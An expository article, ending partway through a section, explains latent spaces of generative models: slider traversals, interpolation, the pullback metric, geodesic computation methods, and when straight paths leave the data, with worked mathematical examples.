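# Straight and curved paths through the latent space of generative models

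## What does a slider on a latent coordinate show?

A generative model consists of one or more neural networks that produce new data resembling the training examples. Many of these models start from a short list of numbers, the latent code, and turn it into an image, a sound or a molecule. A model of faces may use 512 numbers for a picture of a million pixels. All the possible codes form the latent space, and every face the model can produce comes from at least one of them.

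In most models, nobody assigns meanings to the 512 numbers in a code beforehand. To find out what one number does, people usually attach it to a slider, keep the others constant, and see whether the face ages, turns to the left or doesn't change. The slider moves the code along a straight line. Straight lines are easy to describe, but the network that turns codes into images is nonlinear, and since about 2017 researchers have computed curved paths that follow the model's geometry instead.

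### Generators and their codes

The generator is the network g that maps a latent code z to an output g(z). Some models also have an encoder, which maps an image to a code. A model built from an encoder and a generator is called an autoencoder, and its generator is also called a decoder.

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE). For each image, its encoder returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate, which define a Gaussian distribution of codes. Training draws a code from this distribution, decodes it, and adjusts the encoder and decoder so that the result resembles the original image. A penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, pulls each image's distribution towards a fixed Gaussian prior, N(0, I), under which the coordinates are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. For a single coordinate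 the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. If that holds for every image, the coordinate carries no information and cannot help the decoder reconstruct the image. This is why a VAE often has sliders that do nothing. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) multiplied the penalty by a factor β greater than 1, with the aim of getting coordinates that each control one property of the image, which is called disentanglement.

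A generative adversarial network (GAN) normally has no encoder. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a generator to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, misclassifies as real. They trained the discriminator to estimate the probability that an image came from the training data. The generator's input codes are random draws from a prior, which was uniform in early GANs and a standard Gaussian in later ones, according to *StyleGenes* (2023). Without an encoder, anyone who wants to start from a real photograph has to search for a code that reproduces it.

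StyleGAN, a GAN best known for generating faces, has two latent spaces, Z and W, each with 512 dimensions. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) described it in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. An eight-layer mapping network f takes a code z, drawn from the usual Gaussian in Z, and turns it into a second code w = f(z) in W. The code w then sets the scale and offset of the features at each layer of the network that generates the image.

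"A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks" justifies the intermediate space W by the shape of the training data. Suppose the training set contains no long-haired men. The Gaussian prior on Z leaves no gap for that combination, so the generator must stretch the existing combinations to fill the space, which bends the lines of constant hair length. W does not have to follow any fixed distribution, so the mapping network f, which takes Z to W, can undo some of the bending. The long-haired men are an illustration, not a measurement, but W was better behaved than Z in the paper's own tests. Because f is nonlinear, a straight line in Z generally becomes a curve in W, so a description of a slider's path as straight needs to specify the space.

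Diffusion models are trained by adding noise to real images in many small steps and teaching a network to remove it. Generation starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly until an image remains. If this procedure is deterministic, the starting noise can serve as a latent code, but it has as many entries as the image, or as the compressed version of the image that many current systems use. A slider on one entry would change the noise at a single spot, so researchers often look for editable directions in the network's internal activations instead.

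### Making a slider display

Write z₀ for the starting code and eᵢ for the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The slider follows the path

z(t) = z₀ + t·eᵢ.

To make a typical display, researchers encode a seed image to get z₀, vary coordinate i from −3 to 3 in equal steps, decode each code, and place the outputs side by side in a row. Then they look at the row and name it, for example "smile" or "azimuth". There is usually one row per coordinate.

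*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) followed this recipe on data simple enough to check. Each image showed one blurred blob on a black canvas, and only the blob's horizontal and vertical position varied. A β-VAE with β = 150 used two coordinates for the two positions, and small steps along either moved the blob a little. A plain VAE spread the same two positions over four coordinates. Its rows of images looked equally smooth across much of the latent space, but in places a small step made the blob jump. Some of the images decoded near these jumps were poor or contained two blobs.

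The recipe hides a number of choices, and published displays make them differently.

Making a slider requires choosing a starting latent code. Higgins and colleagues encoded seed images to get starting codes for their VAEs, but used random codes for InfoGAN, a GAN variant they included for comparison. *Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder* (2021) instead set every coordinate to zero except the one being varied. With a nonlinear generator, the same coordinate can have different effects from different starts, so a row of images made from one start is evidence only of the coordinate's effect from that start. This is why Higgins and colleagues showed several seed images for each coordinate.

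The direction is also a choice. A standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so the prior alone gives no reason to prefer the coordinate axes to any other set of perpendicular directions. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications*, moved codes along directions computed from the generator and ranked by how strongly each changes the image.

Slider ranges vary widely between papers. Burgess and colleagues used ±3. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) used ±2.5, *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders* (2022) used ±5, and *Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder* used ±10. Under the Gaussian prior, a coordinate falls outside ±2.5 about once in 80 draws, outside ±3 about once in 370, outside ±5 about once in 1.7 million, and outside ±10 practically never. The images at the ends of a very wide row therefore come from codes that the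 prior would almost never produce.

Even ±3 can be too wide, since the codes of real images may cover only part of the prior's range. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) describes VAEs in which some coordinates had a standard deviation much less than 1. With a hypothetical standard deviation of 0.2, a slider at 3 would be fifteen standard deviations from the middle of the data. The paper took the smallest and largest value of each coordinate over a batch of 128 images and multiplied both by 1.5. This adapts the range to each coordinate, but the ends of the range still usually lie well past the most extreme image in the batch. *The Transitive Information Theory and its Application to Deep Generative Models* (2022) also scaled the range, varying each coordinate up to 2.5 standard deviations either side of its mean.

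The range a slider covers also depends on whether its value t replaces the coordinate or is added to it. *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders* first set the chosen coordinate to zero, so t was the coordinate's value. Without that step, if t runs from −3 to 3 and the seed image's coordinate is 1.2, the row runs from −1.8 to 4.2. Two rows with the same labels can therefore cover different ranges of the coordinate.

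Equal steps are a convention, and they cover unequal shares of the prior's probability. In a row from −3 to 3, the step from 0 to 1 covers 34 per cent and the step from 2 to 3 about 2 per cent. Kingma and Welling instead spaced the codes for their grids of digits and faces evenly in probability, which puts them closer together near zero and further apart towards the tails. Neither spacing makes the images change at an even rate. Wang and Ponce took equal latent steps from the same image in several directions and found that the image changed much faster along some than along others.

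A slider that moves one coordinate and holds the others constant can still change several properties of the image. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* displayed the best-ranked of 130 β-VAEs on images that varied in rotation and lighting, and every coordinate changed both rotation and lighting. StyleGAN's generator also takes in random noise at every layer, which decides details such as the placement of individual hairs. If that noise changes between frames, the hairs will move even when the slider does not.

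Last, someone chooses which coordinates to show. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025), which applies VAEs to images of galaxies, shows the six most sensitive of ten coordinates in its main figure and leaves fuller results to a supplement. This is a reasonable use of space, but it can misrepresent the typical coordinate. In the plain VAE in *Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder*, only two coordinates were very active, and most of the others had little effect on the output.

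### Traversal and interpolation

A slider display shows a traversal, which starts from one code and follows a direction to the end of a chosen range. An interpolation instead fills in the codes between two given endpoints. The simplest is the straight line (1 − t)·zₐ + t·z_b, with t running from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues printed examples in 2014 in which a handwritten 1 turns into a 5 and a 7 into a 1. Karras and colleagues used straight interpolation in W. In Z, where they normalise the codes to a common length, they used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc and keeps that length.

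Much of the literature on curved paths concerns interpolation, where a straight path and a curved path join the same two codes, so one can compare which is shorter or passes through better images. A slider has no second code of independent interest. Replacing its line with a curve requires deciding whether the curve should end at the same code as the slider or only start in the same direction. Either way, the curve will usually change other coordinates too, and then it no longer shows the effect of coordinate i alone. A result in favour of curved interpolation is therefore some reason to distrust a slider, but it does not provide a better one.

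### Measuring the change in an image

Judging whether a path is long or uneven requires an output distance, a number for how much two images differ. The simplest method is to subtract pixels, but this gives a large distance between a photograph and a copy shifted sideways by a few pixels. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares features from a neural network instead. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) found that such features matched human judgements of similarity better than older formulas did, and used a large set of those judgements to calibrate the features.

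The computation sends both images through a network trained for another task, commonly the classifier VGG16, and records the activations at several layers. In the notation of Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GAN-based Facial Attribute Manipulation*, slightly simplified,

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖aₗ ⊙ (yₗₚ − y′ₗₚ)‖².

Here yₗₚ and y′ₗₚ are the two images' activations at layer l and position p, scaled to unit length, and Nₗ is the number of positions. The vector aₗ holds one learned weight per channel, which multiplies the difference in that channel. With VGG16, *AEROBLADE* (2024) takes the activations from five layers. A different network or different weights would change the distances, and so which steps of a slider count as large.

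FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced, compares two sets of images. It computes features of real and generated images with a classifier called Inception, summarises each set by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and takes the distance between the two Gaussians that these describe:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

A lower FID is better. On a set of 70,000 photographs of faces, Karras and colleagues reported 5.25 for a tuned traditional generator and 4.40 for the full StyleGAN, using 50,000 images in the calculation. A row of ten frames is far too small a sample to calculate FID. The generated images also normally come from random draws from the prior, so a generator can have an excellent FID and still produce nonsense at the far end of a slider.

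### Two worries about the straight line

A 64 by 64 colour image is a list of 12,288 numbers, and nearly all such lists look like static. Researchers commonly assume that real images lie near a surface of far fewer dimensions, the data manifold, which the generator should reproduce. The data support in latent space is the corresponding region of the generator's inputs, which encoded training images or samples from the prior reached during training.

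A straight path through latent space may be unnatural. It is straight in the latent coordinates, which are partly an accident of training, but the images along it may change at an uneven rate or by an indirect route. Karras and colleagues, crediting an observation by Laine, note that a feature absent from both ends of a straight interpolation can appear in the middle. One can quantify this problem by measuring each small latent step by the change it causes in the output, which is the idea behind the pullback metric.

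The slider's line may also pass through regions where the model learned nothing. The generator returns an image for any code, including codes outside the data support, and the slider does not show where the support ends. The risk is most obvious over long ranges, but Karras and colleagues point out that W may contain badly rendered regions even between two codes produced by the mapping network.

The two faults can look alike in a row of images. The plain VAE of Burgess and colleagues drew two blobs with the slider inside the ordinary range of −3 to 3, though every image in its data had only one. We can't tell from the picture alone whether training never reached that code or reached it and left a sharp fold there.

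## In what sense is a latent space curved, and how is a geodesic found?

A latent space with two coordinates is a flat plane, on which every step of 0.1 has the same length. If we instead measure a step by how much it changes the output, the same step in coordinates can have different lengths in different places, and the shortest route between two codes is usually a curve. The space may also be curved in the stricter sense that a globe is curved and a sheet of paper is not. Shortest routes can be curved even in a space that is not curved in this stricter sense, but the literature often conflates the two senses.

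### Measuring a latent step by its effect

Suppose the generator g turns d latent coordinates into D output numbers, such as pixel values. Its Jacobian J at a code z is a table with D rows and d columns. The entry in row a and column i is ∂gₐ/∂zᵢ, the rate at which output number a changes as coordinate i increases. Column i therefore describes what a very small movement of slider i does to the whole image at that code. If g is smooth, a small step δ changes the output by

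g(z + δ) − g(z) ≈ Jδ,

and the squared size of that change is

‖g(z + δ) − g(z)‖² ≈ (Jδ)ᵀ(Jδ) = δᵀ(JᵀJ)δ.

The d by d matrix G(z) = J(z)ᵀJ(z) is called the pullback metric because it pulls the output's measure of distance back to the latent space. Its diagonal entry Gᵢᵢ is the squared rate at which slider i changes the output. The entry Gᵢⱼ is the dot product of columns i and j of J, which is zero when the two sliders change the output in perpendicular directions. These formulas assume plain pixel distance. If the output distance has its own matrix G_X, the metric becomes JᵀG_XJ, the general form in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026).

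A generator with two inputs and two outputs is small enough to check by hand:

g(z₁, z₂) = (e^z₁ cos z₂, e^z₁ sin z₂).

The output is a point in a plane, at distance e^z₁ from the origin and angle z₂. The two columns of J are (e^z₁ cos z₂, e^z₁ sin z₂) and (−e^z₁ sin z₂, e^z₁ cos z₂). They are perpendicular and both have length e^z₁, so G = e^(2z₁)·I, where I is the identity matrix. A latent step of 0.01 in any direction moves the output by about 0.01 at z₁ = 0 and by about 0.02 at z₁ = 0.69, where e^z₁ is about 2.

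*Metrics for Probabilistic Geometries* (Tosi, Hauberg and colleagues, 2014) traces the mathematics to Gauss's 1827 study of surfaces and credits Riemann with extending it to higher dimensions. Tosi and colleagues applied it to Gaussian process latent variable models, which use a probability distribution over possible generators instead of the single trained network in a VAE. When they trained one on images of rotated digits, the codes followed the periodic pattern of the rotation, and a straight line between two codes crossed a region without data. The metric in such a model is random, so they used its average, which makes paths longer where the model is uncertain. *Only Bayes should learn a manifold* (2018) discusses this randomness at length.

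In 2017, three groups extended the method to neural networks: Shao, Kumar and Fletcher in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*; Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg in *Latent Space Oddity*; and Chen, Klushyn and colleagues in *Metrics for Deep Generative Models*. Chen and colleagues credit Tosi's paper with the idea and note that the other two groups worked on it independently at the same time.

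### Length, energy and the geodesic equation

Let γ(t) be a path through the latent space, with t running from 0 to 1, and let γ̇ be its velocity. Adding up the output changes along the path gives its length,

L(γ) = ∫₀¹ √(γ̇ᵀ G(γ) γ̇) dt.

The quantity under the integral is the speed at which the output changes. A path that dawdles at the start and rushes at the end has the same length as one that covers the same route evenly. The path energy does distinguish them:

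E(γ) = ½ ∫₀¹ γ̇ᵀ G(γ) γ̇ dt.

A route's energy E is at least ½L², where L is its length, and equals ½L² only when the output changes at constant speed. Minimising energy therefore finds a route that is short and has a constant speed. Most algorithms use energy instead of length because its formula has no square root, which also makes the calculus easier.

In the worked example, the codes (0, 0) and (0, π/2) produce the outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The straight latent line between the codes keeps z₁ at 0 and increases z₂, so the output travels along a quarter of a circle, with length π/2, or 1.571, and energy 1.234. But the outputs lie in an ordinary plane, where the shortest route is the chord between the two points. The chord's length is √2, or 1.414, about 10% less, and its energy is exactly 1.

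In latent coordinates, the chord is the curve z₁ = −ln(cos z₂ + sin z₂). It starts at z₁ = 0, dips to −0.35 midway and returns to 0. So z₁ changes along the geodesic even though it has the same value at both ends. If z₁ controlled a person's age and z₂ the direction they faced, the shortest path between two views of a forty-year-old would pass through younger faces.

Finding geodesics without such a picture requires an equation. At a minimum of the energy, a slight nudge to the path with its ends fixed makes no difference to first order. Rowan (2025), in *Finding geodesics with the Deep Ritz method*, works through the algebra from there. In the notation of Shao and colleagues, the result is

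d²γⁱ/dt² = −Σⱼₖ Γⁱⱼₖ (dγʲ/dt)(dγᵏ/dt),

where the superscripts are indices, not powers. The numbers Γⁱⱼₖ are the Christoffel symbols,

Γⁱⱼₖ = ½ Σₗ Gⁱˡ (∂Gₗⱼ/∂zₖ + ∂Gₗₖ/∂zⱼ − ∂Gⱼₖ/∂zₗ),

and Gⁱˡ is an entry of the inverse of G.

The left side of the geodesic equation is the acceleration of latent coordinate i, which is zero on a straight line at constant latent speed. On the right, each Christoffel symbol multiplies two components of the velocity, so doubling the speed quadruples the acceleration. Inside the bracket, the two positive terms account for how G changes along the path, and the negative term for how the output speed would change if the path shifted sideways. The inverse of G converts the result into latent units.

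For the worked example, the only symbols that aren't zero are Γ¹₁₁ = 1, Γ¹₂₂ = −1 and Γ²₁₂ = Γ²₂₁ = 1. With dots for derivatives in t, the geodesic equation becomes

z̈₁ = ż₂² − ż₁² and z̈₂ = −2ż₁ż₂.

Movement in z₂ makes the path bend towards larger z₁. The geodesic to (0, π/2) still dips to z₁ = −0.35 because it starts with latent velocity (−1, 1), so it heads inward before bending back out.

For writing code, the better version of the equation is the one in Arvanitidis and colleagues, who give a full derivation. The version in Tosi and colleagues omits a term, and in this example the omission would make the path bend the wrong way.

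### No curvature, and still no straight geodesics

Intrinsic curvature is the part of a surface's geometry that no change of coordinates can remove. Shao and colleagues give the example of a sheet of paper with a straight line drawn on it. Rolling up the sheet without creasing it bends the line in space, but the line keeps its length and is still the shortest route along the paper. The rolled sheet has zero intrinsic curvature. A globe has intrinsic curvature everywhere, so no flat map can show all its distances correctly.

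For a metric on two coordinates of the form n(z)²·I, a formula gives the curvature K at each point:

K = −(∂²ln n/∂z₁² + ∂²ln n/∂z₂²) / n².

In the worked example n = e^z₁, so ln n = z₁, both second derivatives are zero, and K = 0, as expected for outputs that lie in a plane. With n = 2/(1 + z₁² + z₂²), the same formula gives K = 1 everywhere, the curvature of a sphere of radius 1. Rowan uses metrics of this form to trace light through a material with refractive index n and describes them as flat. That is true of the worked example but not in general.

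The example's latent space is therefore as flat as a sheet of paper, yet the straight line from (0, 0) to (0, π/2) is 11% longer than the shortest path. The coordinates cause the extra length, just as the lines of a distorted grid printed on the paper would not be the shortest routes across it. Every straight latent line, travelled at constant latent speed, is a geodesic only if the Christoffel symbols all vanish, which requires G to be the same at every code. Zero curvature guarantees that coordinates with this property exist, at least locally, but not that training found them.

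When the metric varies from code to code, straight latent lines can be poor routes, but the latent space isn't necessarily curved. The worked example has such a metric and no curvature. Two of the founding papers blur this distinction. Arvanitidis and colleagues showed that distance depends on the local Jacobian and concluded that the latent space is curved, which doesn't follow. Shao and colleagues found little curvature in their VAEs and inferred that straight latent lines approximate geodesics, which doesn't follow either. They also compared the lengths of straight and curved paths directly, and that evidence doesn't depend on the inference.

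A straight line on a map can follow the shortest route even when the surface being mapped is curved. Navigators use the gnomonic projection, on which every straight line is part of a great circle, the shortest route on a globe. Equal distances on this map don't correspond to equal distances on the ground, so a point moving across the map at constant speed would follow the shortest route at an uneven speed on the ground.

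The slider for z₁ in the worked example behaves similarly. It moves the output in a straight line away from the origin, which is the shortest route, but at an uneven speed. The step from −1 to 0 moves the output by 0.63, and the step from 0 to 1 moves it by 1.72. The slider for z₂ moves the output at an even speed, but along a circle instead of the shortest route.

Changing the latent coordinates changes a slider's outputs but not those of a geodesic between the same two outputs. If the latent coordinates were the output's horizontal and vertical positions, G would be I everywhere, and a straight line would join (1, 0) to (0, 1) along the chord. The geodesic's outputs would be the same as before. A slider's outputs depend on how training happened to arrange the coordinates, while a geodesic between two given outputs depends on the surface the generator produces and the chosen output distance.

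This doesn't make the geodesic the better path, because it can pass through regions with no data. Suppose the training data fill only a ring around the origin, with radius between 0.9 and 1.1. The straight latent line stays at radius 1, in the middle of the ring. The geodesic is a chord that comes within 0.71 of the origin, and nearly four-fifths of it lies outside the ring. The shortest path that stays inside the ring bends around the inner edge and has length 1.474. JᵀJ doesn't encode where the data lie, so a method that minimises length alone will choose the chord. Some metrics add a term for the generator's uncertainty to discourage this.

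### Finding a path between two codes

Most methods for finding a geodesic place points only along the path, because a grid over the whole latent space can have too many points to search. Tosi and colleagues rejected running a standard shortest-path search on a grid because the number of points grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Ten values per coordinate make 100 points in two dimensions, but 10³² in the 32 dimensions of Shao and colleagues' image models.

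The algorithm of Shao and colleagues begins with the straight line and improves it:

1. Place codes z₀, z₁, …, z_T at equal intervals on the straight line between the two given codes.
2. Decode them all and compute the discrete energy, E = (1/(2δt)) Σᵢ ‖g(zᵢ₊₁) − g(zᵢ)‖², where δt = 1/T.
3. At each interior code, compute the gradient −(1/δt) J(zᵢ)ᵀ [g(zᵢ₊₁) − 2g(zᵢ) + g(zᵢ₋₁)].
4. Move each interior code a little against its gradient, and repeat until the gradients are close to zero.

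The square bracket in step 3 is twice the gap between an output and the average of its two neighbours. Multiplying by Jᵀ keeps only the part of this gap that a change in the code can close. On a curved surface, the gap that remains at the end is perpendicular to the surface.

With T = 2, the worked example has one interior code. It starts at (0, π/4), where its output is (0.71, 0.71), while its neighbours' outputs average (0.5, 0.5). The gradient is (1.17, 0), so the algorithm lowers z₁ without changing z₂. It stops at z₁ = −0.35, where the output equals the neighbours' average of (0.5, 0.5).

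This procedure needs only first derivatives, and backpropagation can compute the product in step 3 without writing out J, which would have about 1.5 billion entries for a code of 512 numbers and a colour image of a million pixels. Shao and colleagues still found the generator's Jacobian slow to compute, so they replaced its transpose with the encoder's Jacobian, which was faster. They state that the two versions stop at the same path. This is true only if the encoder inverts the generator exactly and ignores changes perpendicular to the surface, and a trained encoder is not guaranteed to do either.

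Recent papers still minimise energy in much the same way. *Curveball Steering* (2026) fixes the ends of a path and optimises the points between them, and *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025) uses the squared distance between neighbouring decoded points. *Taxonomy-aware Dynamic Motion Generation on Hyperbolic Manifolds* (2025), which works with Gaussian process models like those of Tosi and colleagues, adds a penalty that keeps the points evenly spaced.

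#### Splines and neural curves

A smooth curve needs fewer adjustable numbers than a long list of points. In *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, Michelis and Becker (2021) use a cubic B-spline, a smooth curve shaped by a few control points. Each control point affects only the part of the curve near it. They start with a straight line that has fixed ends and two movable control points, then lower its energy by gradient descent. Whenever the length stops decreasing, they add another control point without changing the curve, then resume the descent.

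Chen and colleagues instead train a small neural network that takes t and returns a code. They shift and rescale its output so that the curve starts and ends at the required points. Rowan fixes the endpoints by adding to the straight line a network's output multiplied by sin(πt), which is zero at both ends.

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) trains one network on many pairs of endpoints. The trained network returns a curve for a new pair without further optimisation. Training minimises the average length over the sampled pairs, so the curve for a particular pair may be longer than the one a separate search would find.

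#### Solving the equation, and faster optimisers

Instead of minimising energy, one can solve the geodesic equation numerically with both ends fixed, as Tosi and colleagues and Arvanitidis and colleagues did with standard solvers. This requires the derivatives of G, and so the second derivatives of the generator. In 512 dimensions, the equation involves about 67 million distinct Christoffel symbols at each code. Michelis and Becker found that solving it took much more computation than direct minimisation and didn't consistently give shorter curves. The equation's advantage is that it can be used to measure how close a curve is to being a geodesic.

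Rygaard and Hauberg (2025) call reliable computation of geodesics "a constant source of frustration" and propose a faster optimiser, *GEORCE*. It starts from a straight line and treats each step along it as an unknown. Each round holds G and its first derivatives fixed at their values on the current path, which leaves a quadratic problem with an exact solution. The algorithm then moves part or all of the way to that solution, choosing a distance that lowers the energy, and recalculates G. If G is constant, one round is enough.

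They compare the work per round for a path of T points in d dimensions:

| Method | Work per round | Second derivatives of the energy? | Speed near a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | proportional to T·d² | no | slow (linear) |
| Quasi-Newton | proportional to T²·d² | no | faster (superlinear) |
| Newton | proportional to T·d³ | yes | fast (quadratic) |
| GEORCE | proportional to T·d³ | no | close to quadratic for many points |

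A round of GEORCE takes more computation than a round of gradient descent when d is large, but GEORCE needs fewer rounds. In the GEORCE benchmarks, it was much faster overall and found shorter curves. *A Likely Geometry of Generative Models* (2025) extends GEORCE to energies with an extra term that draws paths towards regions of high density.

#### Searching a graph of real examples

*Fast Approximate Geodesics for Deep Generative Models* (2019) returns to shortest-path search but uses encoded data in place of a grid. For a model of clothing images, it encoded 2,000 images, connected each code to its 20 nearest neighbours by straight latent segments, and measured the output length of every segment. A standard search algorithm, A*, then searches for the shortest chain of segments between two images. This method needs no second derivatives, and the slow step of measuring the segments is done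 only once. Because the path can only run along segments between encoded images, how well it approximates the geodesic depends on how well those images cover the space.

A* is guaranteed to find the shortest chain only if it never overestimates the remaining distance. The paper's estimate is the length of the curve that the straight latent line to the target traces in output space. In the worked example, this estimate would be 1.571 when the true distance is 1.414, so the search could return a longer chain. The straight-line distance between the two outputs would be a safe estimate, because no path along the surface can be shorter.

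#### A shorter path may not be the shortest

All the methods that adjust a curve can stop before reaching a geodesic. Michelis and Becker say they can't claim to have found a geodesic, only a curve shorter than the straight line. Even a geodesic may not be the shortest path. On a globe, two cities are joined by two routes along the same great circle, one in each direction. Both satisfy the geodesic equation, though one may be far longer.

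Rowan gives the example of light travelling from the top of a cube to the bottom, where a helical tube lets it travel much faster than it does in the surrounding material. When the difference in speed is large enough, the quickest path follows the helix. An optimiser using an ordinary neural curve instead settled on a nearly straight line, because the first turns of a winding path take the light diagonally through the slow material and increase the travel time. A network with sinusoidal activations got stuck on a similar path.

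Rygaard and Hauberg prove that GEORCE has global convergence, which means that it reaches a local minimum from any valid starting path, but not necessarily the shortest path overall. On a torus, a surface shaped like a ring doughnut, the starting curve determines which way round the hole the result goes. They recommend running the algorithm from several starting curves and keeping the shortest result. A search that starts only from the straight line may therefore underestimate how much shorter a curved path could be.

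### Shooting and parallel translation

The closest counterpart to a slider is a geodesic that starts from the same code in the same direction. Computing this geodesic is called shooting. The geodesic equation has exactly one solution for a given starting code and velocity, though the solution may exist only for a limited time.

In the worked example, a geodesic shot from (0, 0) along coordinate 2 moves the output vertically from (1, 0) in a straight line. In latent coordinates the path is z₁ = −ln cos z₂. By the time z₂ reaches π/3, z₁ has risen to 0.69 and the output is twice as far from the origin as at the start. The path never reaches z₂ = π/2. The slider would have changed the output in the same way at first, but it would have kept z₁ at 0 and taken the output round the circle.

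Shooting can also find a path between two codes, by adjusting the starting velocity until the path hits the target. For the target (0, π/2), a natural first guess is the velocity of the straight line, (0, π/2), but after one unit of time this path reaches about (0.62, 1.00). The correct velocity is (−1, 1). Rowan notes that every guess requires solving the equation along the whole path, plus further solutions to find how the endpoint depends on the velocity. Rygaard and Hauberg add that convergence can depend on the first guess and that the method works poorly in many dimensions.

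Shao and colleagues avoid the Christoffel symbols by shooting in the output space. Each step moves the output a short distance along its current velocity, which usually takes it slightly off the surface. Passing the result through the encoder and then the generator brings it back. The velocity no longer quite lies along the surface, so before the next step the algorithm projects it onto the directions spanned by the columns of the Jacobian J and restores its original length. This projection requires a singular value decomposition of J at every step, a standard but computationally intensive matrix calculation. A GAN without an encoder would need another way to return to the surface.

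This algorithm updates the velocity by parallel translation, which carries a direction along a path while turning it as little as the surface allows. A geodesic is a path whose own velocity stays parallel in this sense. To translate another direction, the algorithm follows a given path and repeats the projection and rescaling at each point.

Shao and colleagues use parallel translation to make analogies between images. If a and b show the same face with the mouth closed and open, they carry the direction from a to b over to a third face, c, and follow it from there. If distance in the latent space is Euclidean, this reduces to adding z_b − z_a to the code of c.

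In the worked example, the two recipes move the output in perpendicular directions. At (0, 0), a small increase in z₂ moves the output vertically. Parallel translation to (0, π/2) keeps that direction vertical, because the outputs lie in a plane. But at (0, π/2) the output is directly above the origin, so moving it vertically upward means increasing z₁ instead of z₂. Copying the latent direction unchanged would still increase z₂, which moves the output horizontally at this point.

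Small detours don't change the translated direction on a flat surface like this one, but they do on a globe. If an arrow pointing north is carried from the equator to the North Pole, down the meridian 90° to the east, and back along the equator to where it started, it ends up pointing east. Such a mismatch after a closed loop is a sign of intrinsic curvature, and it means an analogy can depend on the route between the images.

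### What the generator has to satisfy

The geodesic equation requires a generator with two continuous derivatives. Arvanitidis and colleagues suggest activation functions that are smooth enough, such as tanh, the sigmoid and softplus. Shao and colleagues used the exponential linear unit, whose slope is continuous but whose second derivative can jump. This was enough for their algorithms, which use only first derivatives.

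The widely used ReLU activation, max(0, x), doesn't meet the requirement. A network of only linear layers and ReLUs is linear within each of many small regions, so G is constant inside a region and jumps at its border. The Christoffel symbols are therefore zero wherever they exist. A solver that uses only these values would return a straight line, because it would miss the bending, all of which happens at the borders. Discrete energy can still measure a path because it compares outputs directly, but its gradient can change abruptly.

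The Jacobian must also have full column rank, which means that every small latent step changes the output to first order. Otherwise, some latent steps have length zero and G has no inverse. The idle coordinates of a VAE nearly violate this condition. Moving along one adds almost no energy to a path, so many different latent paths have nearly the same energy, and an algorithm has little basis for choosing among them.

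*Curveball Steering* adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to its metric, which gives every latent step a nonzero length and makes the metric invertible. This also mixes in ordinary Euclidean distance in the latent space, so the path depends on the size of that multiple. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* uses a penalty on regions with little data to constrain paths where its Jacobian is nearly degenerate.

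Checking the rank at every possible code is not feasible, so Shao and colleagues propose checking that each weight matrix has the highest rank its shape allows and that the activation function is smooth and monotonic. These conditions are enough only if no layer is narrower than the one before it and the activation's slope is never zero. A narrowing layer always discards some directions, even at its maximum rank, and these may include one that the latent coordinates control.

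Full rank is a local property, so the surface can still cross or overlap itself. In the worked example, increasing z₂ by 2π gives the same output. The straight latent line from (0, 0) to (0, 2π) therefore takes the output around a full circle, back to where it started.

Full rank also does not guarantee that a shortest path exists. *Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds* (2026) assumes only that a geodesic connects nearby points. The codes (0, 0) and (0, π) show why it is sensible to limit the assumption this way. The straight line between their outputs, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), passes through the origin, which no code can produce because e^z₁ is never zero. Paths that pass closer to the origin have lengths approaching 2, but none has length exactly 2, so there is no shortest path.

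A discrete algorithm can hide this failure. With three segments, minimising the discrete energy for these two codes places the interior outputs at (1/3, 0) and (−1/3, 0), giving a total length of exactly 2. But the angle z₂ jumps from 0 to π in the middle segment. Filling in that segment with a straight latent line produces a half circle of length 1.05 in the output, compared with the 0.67 the algorithm computed. Decoding extra codes between neighbouring points can catch such jumps with little extra computation.

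## When does a straight path leave the data?

Papers on latent spaces often say that a path leaves the data or falls off the manifold. This can mean that the path leaves the surface of images the generator can produce, the region where the prior puts most of its probability, the region that encoded training images occupy, or the set of realistic images. A path can leave one of these without leaving the others, so each needs its own check.

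Every path through the generator's input space, whether straight or geodesic, produces only images on the generator's output surface, because that surface is defined as the set of all images g(z). Averaging the pixels of two images leaves the surface and gives a double exposure instead of an intermediate image. A straight path in StyleGAN's W can also leave the surface, because the point halfway between f(zₐ) and f(z_b) may not equal f(z) for any z, and its image may then be one that no code in Z produces.

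Realism matters most to someone looking at a row of images, but it has no formula. Researchers judge it by eye, with a classifier, or with a score such as FID. The prior and the encoded data help predict realism, but imperfectly. If a VAE does not use eight of its ten coordinates, the encoder's mean codes are much shorter than typical draws from the prior, but this does not make the images less realistic. Conversely, the unrealistic two-blob images of Burgess and colleagues came from codes well within the prior's ordinary range.

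### The length of a Gaussian code

Each squared coordinate of a random code from N(0, I) averages 1, so in d dimensions the squared norm ‖z‖² averages d. For d = 512, the norm is close to √512, or 22.6. Its standard deviation is about 0.7 whatever the number of dimensions, so when d is large, nearly all the probability lies in a shell that is thin compared with its radius.

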